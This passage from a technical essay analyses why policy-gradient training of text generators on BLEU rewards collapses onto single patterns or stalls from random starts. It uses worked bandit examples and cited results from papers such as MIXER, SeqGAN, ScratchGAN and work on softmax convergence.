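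The X-ray result shows that a constant output can beat a model's attempts to describe its inputs, but not that a constant output is the best possible one. The versions that Harzig and colleagues chose scored about 11 to 12 out of 100 on the validation images, and the constant paragraph was in the same low range. A model that wrote the correct report for each image would have scored 100. If reward training had led a generator to the constant paragraph and kept it there, "local optimum" would have been a reasonable description, but it isn't one for a copied caption with a perfect score.

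### When "local optimum" is the right name

For unconditional PG-BLEU, the name could apply to a generator stuck on "a man riding a wave on a bench", which scores 0.946, but not to one stuck on the surfboard caption, which scores 1. Someone reading their samples would find both equally collapsed.

A score below the maximum would support Lu and colleagues' explanation without proving it. Training might have been too short, or it might have reached a plateau where the gradient was too small for visible progress. J is linear in the sentence probabilities, so whenever a generator earns less than 1, shifting a little probability from a lower-scoring sentence to a copied caption increases the expected reward. If training could adjust each sentence's probability freely, there would be no local optimum below the global one. Any such local optimum must come from the network, whose parameters affect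 many sentences at once.

A collapsed generator does not necessarily get a high BLEU score. TextGAN had the clearest measured collapse of the adversarial generators in Lu and colleagues' survey. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, its BLEU-4 against the training captions was 0.596, barely above the 0.570 of maximum likelihood. TextGAN did not train on BLEU, so its result does not indicate what PG-BLEU earned, but it shows that highly repetitive output can score well below the maximum.

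To tell whether PG-BLEU had reached a local or a global optimum, we would need the repeated pattern's BLEU score against the references that supplied the reward. Lu and colleagues measured their other models' BLEU scores against test data, so a comparable score for PG-BLEU would not have settled the question. A generator that repeated an unusual training caption could score poorly on test data while earning a perfect reward in training.

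## How policy-gradient updates settle on one pattern

With fixed references, a collapsed generator and a varied one can earn the same BLEU reward, so the rewards alone do not explain why training ends with a single pattern. The updates are easiest to follow in a generator that chooses among a few complete patterns, each with its own logit θᵢ, probability pᵢ and fixed reward rᵢ. Let V = Σ pⱼ rⱼ be its current expected reward. Raising θᵢ slightly raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Weighting these changes by the rewards gives

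dJ/dθᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) rᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ pᵢ pⱼ rⱼ = pᵢ (rᵢ − V)

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) build their analysis on this formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The factor rᵢ − V is the pattern's advantage. The factor pᵢ appears because the generator learns only from the text it produces, so a rare pattern gets only a small update even if its reward is high.

### How a mediocre pattern overtakes a better one

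Suppose three patterns have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the generator starts with probabilities of 0.001, 0.299 and 0.7. The expected reward V is 0.2204. The gradient is 0.001 × 0.6796, or about 0.0007, for the best pattern's logit and 0.299 × 0.2796, or about 0.0836, for the mediocre pattern's logit. The mediocre pattern's logit rises about 123 times as fast, even though the best pattern has more than twice the advantage.

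Repeating the exact update with a step size of 1 gives approximately these values:

| Updates | Best (0.9) | Mediocre (0.5) | Poor (0.1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.700 | 0.220 |
| 10 | 0.00097 | 0.732 | 0.267 | 0.394 |
| 100 | 0.00027 | 0.985 | 0.014 | 0.494 |
| 1,000 | 0.00009 | 0.9986 | 0.0013 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |

The best pattern's logit rises at every update, but its probability falls at first because the mediocre pattern's logit rises faster and the probabilities must sum to 1. The probability stops falling at about 0.00003, after some 22,000 updates. By then the poor pattern has almost vanished and no longer adds much to the mediocre one's advantage. The best pattern takes over after roughly 86,000 updates. If its initial probability had been ten times lower, this would have taken about a hundred times as many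 updates.

Mei and colleagues plotted a similar case with three options, whose rewards were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the generator came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, it went to the second-best option and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

All these figures use the exact gradient, but real training estimates it from samples. When the best pattern has a probability of 0.001, a batch of 64 samples misses it about 94% of the time. After 10,000 updates in the example, only about one batch in 400 would contain it. Sampling doesn't change the average update, but almost all of the upward push on the best pattern comes from the rare batches that contain it, and a short run may never draw one.

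### Drift among patterns with equal rewards

An early lead also matters when two patterns are equally good. Suppose two copied captions both score 1 and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 is on text that scores 0. V is 0.4, so the gradients are 0.18 for the first caption and 0.06 for the second. After ten exact updates with a step size of 1, the probabilities are about 0.83 for the first caption, 0.09 for the second and 0.08 for the other text. The first caption started three times as likely as the second and is now almost nine times as likely, although both score 1.

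Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this behavior "self-reinforcing" in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. They argue that with exact updates, one of the tied options eventually takes all the probability. The gradient shrinks as V approaches 1, so the last part of the process is slow. Once the generator writes only top-scoring patterns, rᵢ − V is zero for all of them, so the exact gradient is zero.

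Sampled updates can keep changing the generator even then. Suppose there are two captions, each with a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 1, with no baseline and a step size of 1. If the generator samples caption A, the update raises A's probability to 0.73. The next sample is A with probability 0.73, which raises A's probability to 0.82, or B with probability 0.27, which lowers A's probability to 0.39.

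The more likely caption gains more often than the less likely one, but by a smaller amount each time. These effects cancel exactly in the logits, so on average neither caption moves ahead. The generator still moves further from an even split on average, with its KL divergence from that split rising from 0 to 0.12 after one update and to an average of 0.20 after two. A reversal is always possible, but it becomes rare when one caption holds nearly all the probability, because the generator hardly ever samples the other.

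This drift depends on the baseline. If the baseline equals the tied reward exactly, the multiplier r − b is zero and the probabilities stop moving, whatever mixture they have reached. With no baseline, each update pushes up the sampled caption's probability in proportion to the full reward r. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) reports that even a constant reward tends to concentrate a softmax on its most likely tokens.

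*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this drift for a path-finding task. The model gets a start node and a target node in a network of 100 nodes and must write a valid route between them. Many pairs have several valid routes. Any valid route earns a reward of 1, and an invalid route earns 0. With these rewards, no baseline and no KL penalty, a policy-gradient update is the same as maximum likelihood training on the model's own correct answers. Each round trains on a new random sample of those answers, so some routes can become more common and others rarer by chance.

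They prove that, for the choice of the next node, the expected KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the valid choices and the model's own distribution never falls from one update to the next. Sampling from the model's own distribution leaves the expected logits unchanged, as with the two captions. The logarithm of the softmax's denominator is a convex function of the logits, so random changes that leave the average logits unchanged can only raise its expected value, and the expected divergence rises with it.

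The theorem assumes that the model has already ruled out every invalid move and that its next choice depends only on the current node and the target. It does not prove that variety must fall to a single route, but variety did fall that far when Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer without a KL penalty. They took 100 samples for each pair of nodes and counted the distinct correct routes. The count kept falling after training accuracy reached 100%, until the model wrote only one route per pair. Accuracy on unseen pairs also declined as training went on. With a penalty, the model kept more routes but had lower training accuracy.

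BLEU takes many values between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not cover a whole PG-BLEU run. It comes closest to applying once the generator produces only strings with perfect scores.

### Local optimum, saddle or plateau

Training can stop or slow at a local optimum, a saddle or a plateau, which differ in gradient and curvature. At a local optimum, the gradient is zero and the objective does not rise in any direction. At a saddle, the gradient is also zero, but the objective curves upward in some directions and downward in others. On a plateau, the gradient is small but not zero, so training becomes very slow and may speed up again later. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) defines a plateau by the point on the learning curve where progress stops slowing and starts to speed up.

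The three-pattern example has no local optimum at any finite setting of its logits. A softmax gives every pattern nonzero probability, so pᵢ(rᵢ − V) is zero for every pattern only if all the rewards are equal. But the gradient approaches zero as any pattern's probability approaches 1. For this reason, Mei, Zhong and colleagues stress that convergence to a zero gradient is a very weak guarantee, since a generator that always picks the worst option also has a zero gradient.

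At the corner where the mediocre pattern has all the probability, moving 1% of it to the best pattern would raise the expected reward by 0.004, and moving 1% to the poor pattern would lower it by the same amount. The corner is therefore a saddle, and the region around it is a plateau. After 10,000 updates, the largest component of the gradient is about 1,500 times smaller than at the start but still not zero. A plot of the expected reward would look like a flat line at 0.5, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a local optimum.

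When several patterns tie for the maximum reward, every mixture of them is a global optimum. Drift moves the generator toward one of these patterns without changing its expected reward.

### What the convergence theorems promise

There are several proofs that policy gradient eventually finds the best option in tabular problems, where every choice in every situation has its own logit. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that a tabular softmax policy converges to the global optimum with exact gradients and a small enough step size, but they did not say how long this takes.

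Mei, Xiao and colleagues showed that, for a single choice among fixed options, the gap to the best reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by c²t, where t is the number of updates and c is the lowest probability that the best option has during training. If all K options start equally likely, the bound is 5K²/t. For the 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences of the earlier example, K² is 10⁸⁰. A bound that large doesn't guarantee anything about a training run of feasible length, though it doesn't prove that training is slow either.

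Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that convergence can be extremely slow, even with exact gradients. Their proof uses a chain of situations with at most three options in each, a horizon of more than 25 steps, and equal starting probabilities for every option. The number of updates needed to get reasonably close to the optimum grows faster than exponentially with the horizon, because the time to learn each main step is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the step two places before it. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the slowness to the best action having a probability close to zero, as in the three-pattern example.

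Writing a sentence also involves a long chain of choices with a delayed reward, so the result is a reason for caution. But Li and colleagues designed their chain to be hard, and they did not show that writing captions has the same structure.

The theorems for chains of choices also require that training sometimes start from every possible situation. Text generation does not meet this condition, because a text generator always starts from an empty sentence and reaches other prefixes only by writing them. It may therefore stop visiting a promising prefix before it has learned how to continue it. Mei, Xiao and colleagues constructed a problem in which training without this condition permanently settles on a worse policy. However, some situations in that problem cannot be reached from the starting points, whereas every prefix keeps some probability in a text generator.

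### What sampling and the baseline change

For a single choice, the guarantee still holds when updates use samples. Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved that ordinary sampled updates with a small constant step size reach the best option with probability 1, provided that no two options have the same average reward. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant step size. The main reason is that an update raises the sampled option's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the option's current probability. As p nears 1, these increases shrink toward zero, so the generator can still sample the other options. Both papers leave the case of tied rewards open, and ties are common when thousands of captions earn the maximum BLEU.

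Settling on the best option can still take a long time. In a simulation with 10 options, Mei, Zhong and colleagues gave the best one a starting probability of 0.02 or 0.03. Training always settled on it eventually, but only after a long plateau.

Other update rules can commit to a poor option permanently. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied the natural policy gradient, a variant that in effect divides the push on the sampled option by its probability, so the push no longer shrinks toward zero as that probability nears 1. The experiment used two options with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. With that baseline, even the option with reward 0 gets a positive multiplier, so whichever option the policy samples becomes more likely. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the worse option, in order from the smallest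 step size to the largest.

Chung and colleagues found that a higher baseline made the policy less likely to settle early on one action. In a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, they proved that the baseline with the lowest variance could leave the policy permanently stuck on a worse action, while a higher-variance baseline between the two highest rewards guaranteed that it would reach the best one. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged but can change where a particular run ends up. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise finds that a baseline equal to the expected reward lets the natural policy gradient reach the best policy by making its updates less aggressive, even though their variance remains unbounded.

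Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that any method learning only from its own samples can be certain of finding the best option or can converge faster than 1/t, but can't do both. For example, the natural policy gradient converges much faster than the ordinary policy gradient when gradients are exact, but when they are estimated from samples, it has a positive chance of settling on any option, including the worst.

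PG-BLEU uses the ordinary policy gradient, so the proofs of permanent failure do not apply to it. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary policy gradient succeeds in their two-option problem, but they saw it stay near the worse option for a long time when the baseline was negative. Using BLEU with no baseline has a similar effect, because training pushes up the probability of every sampled sentence that scores above zero.

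Subtracting the average reward doesn't always help either. In the simulation with 10 options, it slowed the policy's escape from a mediocre option. While the policy mostly picks that option, the average reward is close to the option's own reward, so a rare sample of the best option is weighted only by the small difference between the two options' rewards. I suspect that for a text generator the choice of baseline matters less than how often it writes a better sentence.

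### What a neural network adds

In a real generator, all sentences share one set of weights, so no sentence has its own logit. If the generator samples "a man riding a wave" and the sentence gets a good score, the update makes "man" more likely after "a". That also raises the probability of "a man is sitting on a bench", which the generator did not sample. The network represents similar prefixes in similar ways, so "riding" probably becomes more likely after "a woman" as well.

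This sharing may explain why the generator repeats a template rather than one sentence. The mediocre pattern with a probability of 0.299 could be a thousand variants with about 0.0003 each. If each variant had a separate logit, its update would be proportional to its own tiny probability. But because the variants share weights, a reward for one also raises the probability of many others, and the template can grow almost as if it were a single option. A better sentence with an unusual structure benefits much less from this sharing.

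Sharing can also create a true local optimum. Suppose a generator writes two-token sentences from the tokens A and B, and its weights force the probability of A to be the same number q in both positions. AA scores 1, BB scores 0.6 and the mixed sentences score 0. The expected reward is

J = q² + 0.6(1 − q)²

This curve is lowest at q = 0.375. From any lower starting value, the gradient pushes q toward 0, where the generator always writes BB and earns 0.6. Increasing q slightly from 0 lowers the reward, because it produces many mixed sentences and almost no AA. A generator with one logit per sentence could shift probability directly from BB to AA. Real networks are far less restricted than this one because they can use the prefix to tell the two positions apart. Still, the example shows how a local optimum could arise even though J is linear in the sentence probabilities.

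Schaul and colleagues studied a milder form of sharing, in which a model had to learn the right action in each of two situations that shared a single bias term. An update that helped in one situation partly undid learning in the other. When the model started with low performance, it often learned one situation first while getting worse at the other, and then plateaued. The plateaus largely disappeared when each situation had its own parameters. They also disappeared when the model was trained on correct answers. Under REINFORCE, the learning signal for a situation is proportional to u(1 − u), where u is the probability of the right action, but with correct answers it is proportional to 1 − u. The extra factor of u also held back the best pattern in the three-pattern example.

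The tabular guarantees no longer apply once weights are shared. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish policy classes that can represent every possible policy from restricted ones, such as neural networks, where training can at best find the best policy in the class. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves global convergence under additional assumptions for a simple kind of sharing, in which each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features, but a network that generates text is much more complicated.

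### Telling the explanations apart in PG-BLEU

The gradient formula is exact for any softmax choice among patterns with fixed rewards. In that setting, a common mediocre pattern can keep a rare better one from becoming common for a very long time. Wang and colleagues' theorem proves that drift occurs under its stated conditions. Either process may have produced the single pattern Lu and colleagues saw, but this is an inference, because nobody has measured how their generator's probabilities changed during training.

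The final reward and repeated runs would both help distinguish the two explanations. If a mediocre pattern took over, runs from the same pretrained generator should tend to end on similar patterns, because the starting probabilities largely determine which pattern dominates. If the generator drifted among perfect-scoring strings, runs with different random seeds could end on different strings.

A true local optimum would be hard to tell from a plateau because both give a flat reward curve below 1, and a longer run might not reveal an escape. A more direct test would be to add a better-scoring sentence to the training samples by hand, correct the updates for its artificial frequency, and check whether the expected reward starts to rise. On a plateau caused by rarity, the reward should rise much sooner than without the added sentence. At a local optimum, small updates toward that sentence would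 lose more reward on the generator's other output than they gained.

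## Why a random start fails and what pretraining supplies

A generator with random weights spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so it produces strings of unrelated words and every good sentence is rare. A good pattern that starts out rare can stay rare for a very long time.

Training a randomly initialized generator on BLEU can fail in two ways. The generator can stall because nearly all its samples earn the same reward, which gives the updates no basis for making one sample more likely than another. It can also find a string that earns slightly more than the rest and concentrate its output on that string.

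### Stalling and narrowing

Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words and the references are 10,000 captions of ten words each. The captions contain at most 70,000 different four-word sequences, out of 10¹⁶ possible ones. A random ten-word sentence has seven chances to match one of them, so only about one random sentence in 20 billion gets an unsmoothed BLEU-4 above zero. The rest score 0, and a generator cannot learn which of its sentences are better if they all score 0. A generator first trained by maximum likelihood starts well above zero. The one trained by Zhu and colleagues scored 0.570 against its training captions.

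Smoothing gives random text a small reward. The table reuses the three captions about the surfer, the bench and the dog, with the small-constant smoothing.

| Sentence | Unsmoothed BLEU-4 | Smoothed BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| wave dog is beach on | 0 | 0.080 |
| a man a man a | 0 | 0.135 |
| a man on a bench | 0 | 0.334 |

"A man a man a" scores higher than the jumble because it contains one word pair from the captions. If it becomes common before the generator has written anything better, it has the same head start as the mediocre pattern in the three-pattern example, and the generator may keep repeating this nonsense for a reward of 0.135. Smoothing can therefore end a stall but lead to repetition.

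Without a baseline, drift can begin among worthless sentences even if the generator never produces a matching word pair, because most jumbles of this length score about 0.08.

Entropy and Self-BLEU would distinguish a stalled generator from a narrowed one. A stalled generator still has high entropy, and its samples differ as much as they did at the start. A narrowed generator has low entropy and high Self-BLEU, and its reward has usually risen a little.

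### MIXER's gradual handover

Ranzato and colleagues give the most detailed early account of a failed random start. They count Wᵀ possible outputs, where W is the vocabulary size (typically 10,000 or more) and T is the sentence length (typically 10 to 30 words). A random policy has little chance of finding the good ones.

The paper uses perplexity to show what pretraining changes. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each step. A good language model trained on one of the paper's datasets had a perplexity of 50, while a random one would have a perplexity close to the vocabulary size, about 10,000. At a perplexity of 50, a typical ten-word human sentence has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. At 10,000, its probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. Even the trained model will almost never write that exact sentence, but it will often write something that shares phrases with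 it, which raises the BLEU score.

Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), moves from maximum likelihood to REINFORCE a few tokens at a time:

1. Maximum likelihood trains the generator on whole human sentences, for 20 epochs in summarization and captioning and 25 in translation.
2. For the next five epochs, maximum likelihood still trains all but the last few tokens. The generator samples those last tokens itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the score of the finished sentence. The number of sampled tokens is two in summarization and captioning and three in translation.
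3. Every five epochs, REINFORCE takes over another two or three tokens, until it trains the whole sentence.

Starting at the end of the sentence keeps the search small. The summarization experiment had a vocabulary of 6,828 words and headlines of up to 15 words. Sampling only the last two words allows about 47 million endings, while sampling all 15 allows more than 10⁵⁷ headlines. The generator also learns to finish sentences from human-written openings, which are like the text it has already trained on.

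Plain REINFORCE from a random start never converged within a reasonable time, so Ranzato and colleagues give no scores for it. Training also failed to make progress when they combined the two losses without the gradual schedule. They describe no repeated pattern in either case, so these results are evidence that the generator's training stalled, not that its output narrowed. The results also come from a fairly weak version of REINFORCE, which estimated each expected reward from a single sampled sentence.

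With the schedule, reward training worked on all three tasks. For the scores below, each generator always picked the most likely next word.

| Task and score | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

Scheduled sampling, which uses no reward, achieved about four fifths of the three-point translation gain that MIXER achieved with a BLEU reward, so much of that gain may come from practice on the generator's own output. The evidence that the reward helps is stronger in summarization, where scheduled sampling lowered the score and MIXER raised it by more than three points.

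These experiments do not separate the effect of the schedule from that of pretraining. Earlier users of REINFORCE in vision and speech recognition pretrained with maximum likelihood and then switched directly to REINFORCE. Ranzato and colleagues say that the mixed loss and the more gradual schedule mattered on all their tasks, but their table does not include results for a generator that switched all at once.

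### Stopping pretraining too early

Yu and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining in SeqGAN without changing the rest of the method. Maximum likelihood training took about 150 epochs to converge on the synthetic task. When they stopped it after 20 epochs and began adversarial training, the generator improved slowly and unstably. They conclude that this kind of method requires sufficient pretraining.

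One explanation for why a random start fails is that training stalls. SeqGAN's reward is the probability that a sentence is real, as estimated by a second network called the discriminator. When the generator writes almost at random, the discriminator classifies its sentences as fake with high confidence. Almost every choice then earns the same low reward, which gives the generator no direction for improvement.

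Lu and colleagues distinguish SeqGAN's vanishing gradient from mode collapse. They say the gradient vanishes when the discriminator becomes much stronger than the generator and scores all the generator's output near zero. They attribute mode collapse to REINFORCE itself, which keeps raising the probability of the tokens that scored well. They illustrate the vanishing gradient with two discriminators that rank five sentences in the same order. One gives the three worst sentences scores of 10⁻¹⁰ or less, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A generator that writes only bad sentences can learn from the second discriminator because its scores for those sentences differ enough to provide a useful gradient.

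Unlike a discriminator, BLEU does not become stricter during training, so a generator that starts with a useful BLEU signal will not lose it because the scorer has improved. But unsmoothed BLEU-4 gives many outputs a score of zero, so it resembles the stricter of the two discriminators from the start.

### What maximum likelihood supplies

Maximum likelihood doesn't stall this way because the generator imitates human examples, each with a fixed reward of 1, and doesn't have to find good sentences itself. Lu and colleagues add that imitation often reduces variance in reinforcement learning, and they think this is why methods like PG-BLEU usually start with it.

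The extra factor of u in Schaul and colleagues' comparison matters most when the generator is unlikely to choose the right next word. Suppose it gives that word a probability of 0.0001. Each time the word occurs in the training text, maximum likelihood raises its logit by 0.9999 times the step size. Under policy gradient, the average increase is only 0.0001 times the word's advantage.

The same comparison can run in the other direction, by asking what reward would make REINFORCE behave like maximum likelihood. The answer appears in a derivation that de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, take from earlier work. If q(y) is the share of sentence y in the human data and p(y) is its probability under the generator, the reward has to be q(y)/p(y):

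E[(q(y)/p(y)) ∇log p(y)] = Σ p(y) (q(y)/p(y)) ∇log p(y) = Σ q(y) ∇log p(y)

The left side averages over the generator's samples, and the right side is the maximum likelihood gradient. If a caption makes up one ten-thousandth of the data and the generator writes it with probability 10⁻¹⁷, its reward is 10¹³, which exactly offsets how rarely it is sampled. If the generator writes it 1% of the time, the reward drops to 0.01. The average reward is always 1, so in the second case REINFORCE with the average as its baseline would lower the caption's probability.

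Maximum likelihood training therefore counters both stalling and narrowing. A pretrained generator starts BLEU training with varied output and can already earn rewards, but once maximum likelihood training stops, nothing maintains that variety.

### Why the spread of rewards matters

A stall does not require every reward to be zero. The rewards only need to be nearly equal. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any input x,

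‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

Here V(x) is the expected reward for that input, L is the output length, γ measures how strongly the network's logits respond to its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the generator's own outputs. If σ becomes a thousand times smaller, the upper limit on the gradient becomes a hundred times smaller. The formula for this limit does not include the expected reward, so the gradient can vanish whether the generator is doing well or badly.

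The bound applies both to a random generator whose sentences all score 0 and to a narrowed generator that writes only one sentence, which scores 0.4. In both cases the rewards don't vary, so training slows to a halt, even though the random generator produces many different sentences.

Razin and colleagues then looked for small reward spreads in two pretrained language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on a benchmark of seven text tasks. In three of the seven datasets, many inputs had almost no spread in reward and a poor average reward, and reinforcement learning did little for those inputs. Training was still extremely slow in controlled experiments that removed insufficient exploration as a possible cause.

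The usual adjustments (a higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and an entropy bonus) were not enough. Starting with maximum likelihood training on example answers gave a higher final reward and left fewer inputs stuck. On some datasets, doing this initial training on just 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after training on all of them. If a few examples are enough to produce different rewards, pretraining does not have to teach the whole task.

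### Coverage of good answers

Spread describes what the generator earns now. Whether it can reach the best answers depends also on how often the starting model produces them. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all inputs x and answers y

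π₀ is the starting model and π\* is the best model under an objective that combines reward with a KL penalty for moving away from π₀. C is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the starting model before a high reward turns up by chance.

Their main lower bound is on computation. Any learning method that samples from the models needs on the order of C samples, or exp(R/β) if that is smaller, where R is the maximum reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The number of answers that must be scored can be far lower, and for methods that deliberately seek informative answers, it need not depend on coverage. PG-BLEU lacks this advantage because it simply samples from its current policy. An earlier result that Foster and colleagues cite shows that one common method of this kind can also need about C scored answers.

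For a generator whose best policy always writes the same ten-word caption, C is 10⁴⁰ from a uniform start over 10,000 words and about 10¹⁷ from a model with a perplexity of 50. Even 10¹⁷ is too many samples to draw, yet pretrained generators do improve on BLEU. Such a lower bound describes the hardest problems, and BLEU is easier because it gives partial credit, so a generator can move from one matching phrase to two without having sampled the perfect caption. The proofs also assume a KL penalty, which PG-BLEU lacks, and a simplified model in which each answer's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. They support the general claim that the starting model matters, but they give no estimate for a caption generator.

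Exploring step by step may avoid this problem. Under additional assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that it makes the computation needed depend on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole sequences. For a uniform start, the coverage ratio for a single token is at most 10,000. MIXER's schedule has a similar benefit because the generator explores only a few tokens at first.

### A stall in a pretrained model

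A model pretrained on text may still earn no reward when the task is hard and the score gives no partial credit. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small pretrained language model, on 200 short Python programming problems. They used GRPO with groups of four attempts per problem. An attempt earned 1 if the program was correct and 0 otherwise.

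During training, 83% of the attempts received zero reward. In 74% of the groups, all four attempts had the same reward, so each attempt's difference from the group average was zero and the group contributed no update. Learning stalled for about the first 600 steps.

If every attempt had an independent 83% chance of failing, all four would have failed in only about 47% of groups. The actual share was higher, so the failures clustered. The model probably failed some problems nearly every time and solved others fairly often, so the average success rate overstates how much it could learn from the hard ones.

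Plain GRPO eventually got past this stall from the same starting model, reaching a training accuracy of about 0.4, because the model's rare successes were enough to learn from. Early learning was faster when a second language model commented on each failed attempt and the first model tried again. A random generator under unsmoothed BLEU-4 succeeds only once in 20 billion samples, so waiting for it to improve the same way would be hopeless.

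### Training without maximum likelihood pretraining

Several methods have trained text generators from random weights without a separate maximum likelihood phase, so pretraining is one of several remedies for a stall. All of them still rely heavily on human text in some other way.

Ordinary policy gradient samples its training sentences from the generator alone. *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient* (Ding and Soricut, 2017) instead samples them from a distribution that combines the generator's probabilities with the reward, so the sentences lie between what the generator would write and what the reference contains.

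In practice, each word comes from the generator with a fixed probability. Otherwise, it is the word that adds most to the score, given the words so far. If the reference is "a man is sitting in the park" and the generator has just written "in" after "a man is", the best next word is "the", even though the reference has "in" at that position. The loss includes only the words chosen by the score. If the probability of using the generator is zero, the method becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

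They trained on about six million news articles with headlines and used a version of ROUGE as the reward. When the generator supplied 40% of the words, the model scored 37.8 on held-out articles, compared with 35.2 for maximum likelihood. These scores are on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared in order with the reference. On image captions, the best setting scored 1.01 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with several human captions, compared with 0.94 for maximum likelihood. Training took about as many steps as maximum likelihood did.

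Ding and Soricut also tried policy gradient without a baseline or any other way to reduce noise. It produced no meaningful model from a random start and failed to improve on a pretrained generator. Pretraining alone was therefore not enough in their setting, and some of the failures blamed on random starts may be due as much to noisy updates.

*Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (Sabour, Chan and Norouzi, 2018) makes fuller use of the reference. The generator writes every training sequence itself, from the first step. For each partial sequence, an algorithm finds every next token that still allows the best possible final score, and training divides the target probability equally among those tokens.

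The score is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the reference. Suppose the reference is "Sunday" and the generator has written "Sa". If the next letter is "u", the output can end as "Saunday", with "a" as an extra letter. If it is "n", the output can end as "Sanday", with "a" in place of "u". Both are one edit from the reference, the fewest still possible, so "u" and "n" are both correct targets.

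In speech recognition, the method had lower word error rates than maximum likelihood: 9.3% against 10.6% on recordings of Wall Street Journal text, and 4.5% against 5.7% on the easier test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech. The choice of target mattered. When Sabour and colleagues trained a generator only on its own samples but kept the reference's next letter as the target, regardless of what the generator had already written, the error rate on the Wall Street Journal data was 35.6%. A generator can learn from its own early, mostly wrong output as long as each token's target makes sense after the tokens before it.

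Transferring this to PG-BLEU would be difficult. Edit distance builds up step by step, which makes the best continuation easy to compute, whereas BLEU multiplies four precisions over the whole sentence. An unconditional generator also has thousands of references, so the best continuation of almost any prefix would lead toward copying one of many captions. In speech recognition and headline writing, each input has its own reference, so a single repeated output would score badly.

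ScratchGAN, the model of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, is the closest of these methods to PG-BLEU. It writes news sentences without an input and learns through REINFORCE from random initial weights. They argue that a score for the complete sentence would give no learning signal early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell that every sentence is fake. Four changes made up for the missing pretraining:

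- The discriminator reads the sentence word by word and gives each word a reward between −1 and 1. Later rewards count for much less: on news, the reward for the next word has a weight of 0.23, and the one after that about 0.05.
- Each update averages over a large batch of sentences, 512 on news and 768 on Wikipedia text. This produced the largest improvement.
- Several restrictions on the discriminator keep it from memorizing the training data, so that its rewards vary more smoothly.
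- Part of each word's numerical representation comes from GloVe, a set of word vectors computed in advance from a large body of text, and stays fixed during training.

ScratchGAN's generator had a perplexity of 154 on news sentences, compared with 42 for maximum likelihood and 5,725 for a random generator. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three quarters of the way from the random generator to maximum likelihood. Perplexity favors maximum likelihood, which trains on nearly the same quantity. ScratchGAN did slightly better than maximum likelihood on one measure that compares generated and real sentences as a whole. Its samples are recognizably English but often make little sense. One begins "A nice large part of Trump has to plan exactly what Pence would worth".

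De Masson d'Autume and colleagues repeated the training with 50 random seeds, and no run diverged or suffered mode collapse. This is good evidence that REINFORCE from a random start doesn't have to end in a repeated pattern. But the discriminator keeps learning during training, so if the generator repeats one sentence too often, the discriminator can learn to recognize it as fake and lower its reward. BLEU is fixed, so its score for that sentence would never fall. The 50 stable runs are therefore only weak evidence of what would have happened with a BLEU reward and the same batches and word vectors.

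Starting with short texts can also avoid a hopeless search. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) describes a 2017 generator trained adversarially from scratch on sequences of increasing length. Like MIXER's schedule, this limits how many choices the generator has to get right before it gets a useful reward.

Text generators therefore do not always need maximum likelihood pretraining, but one that starts at random and receives only one score per finished sentence seems likely to stall. Each successful method gave the generator information about individual tokens, either directly from the references or through a discriminator trained on human text. None used BLEU against a fixed corpus as the only source of information.

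### What pretraining leaves unsolved

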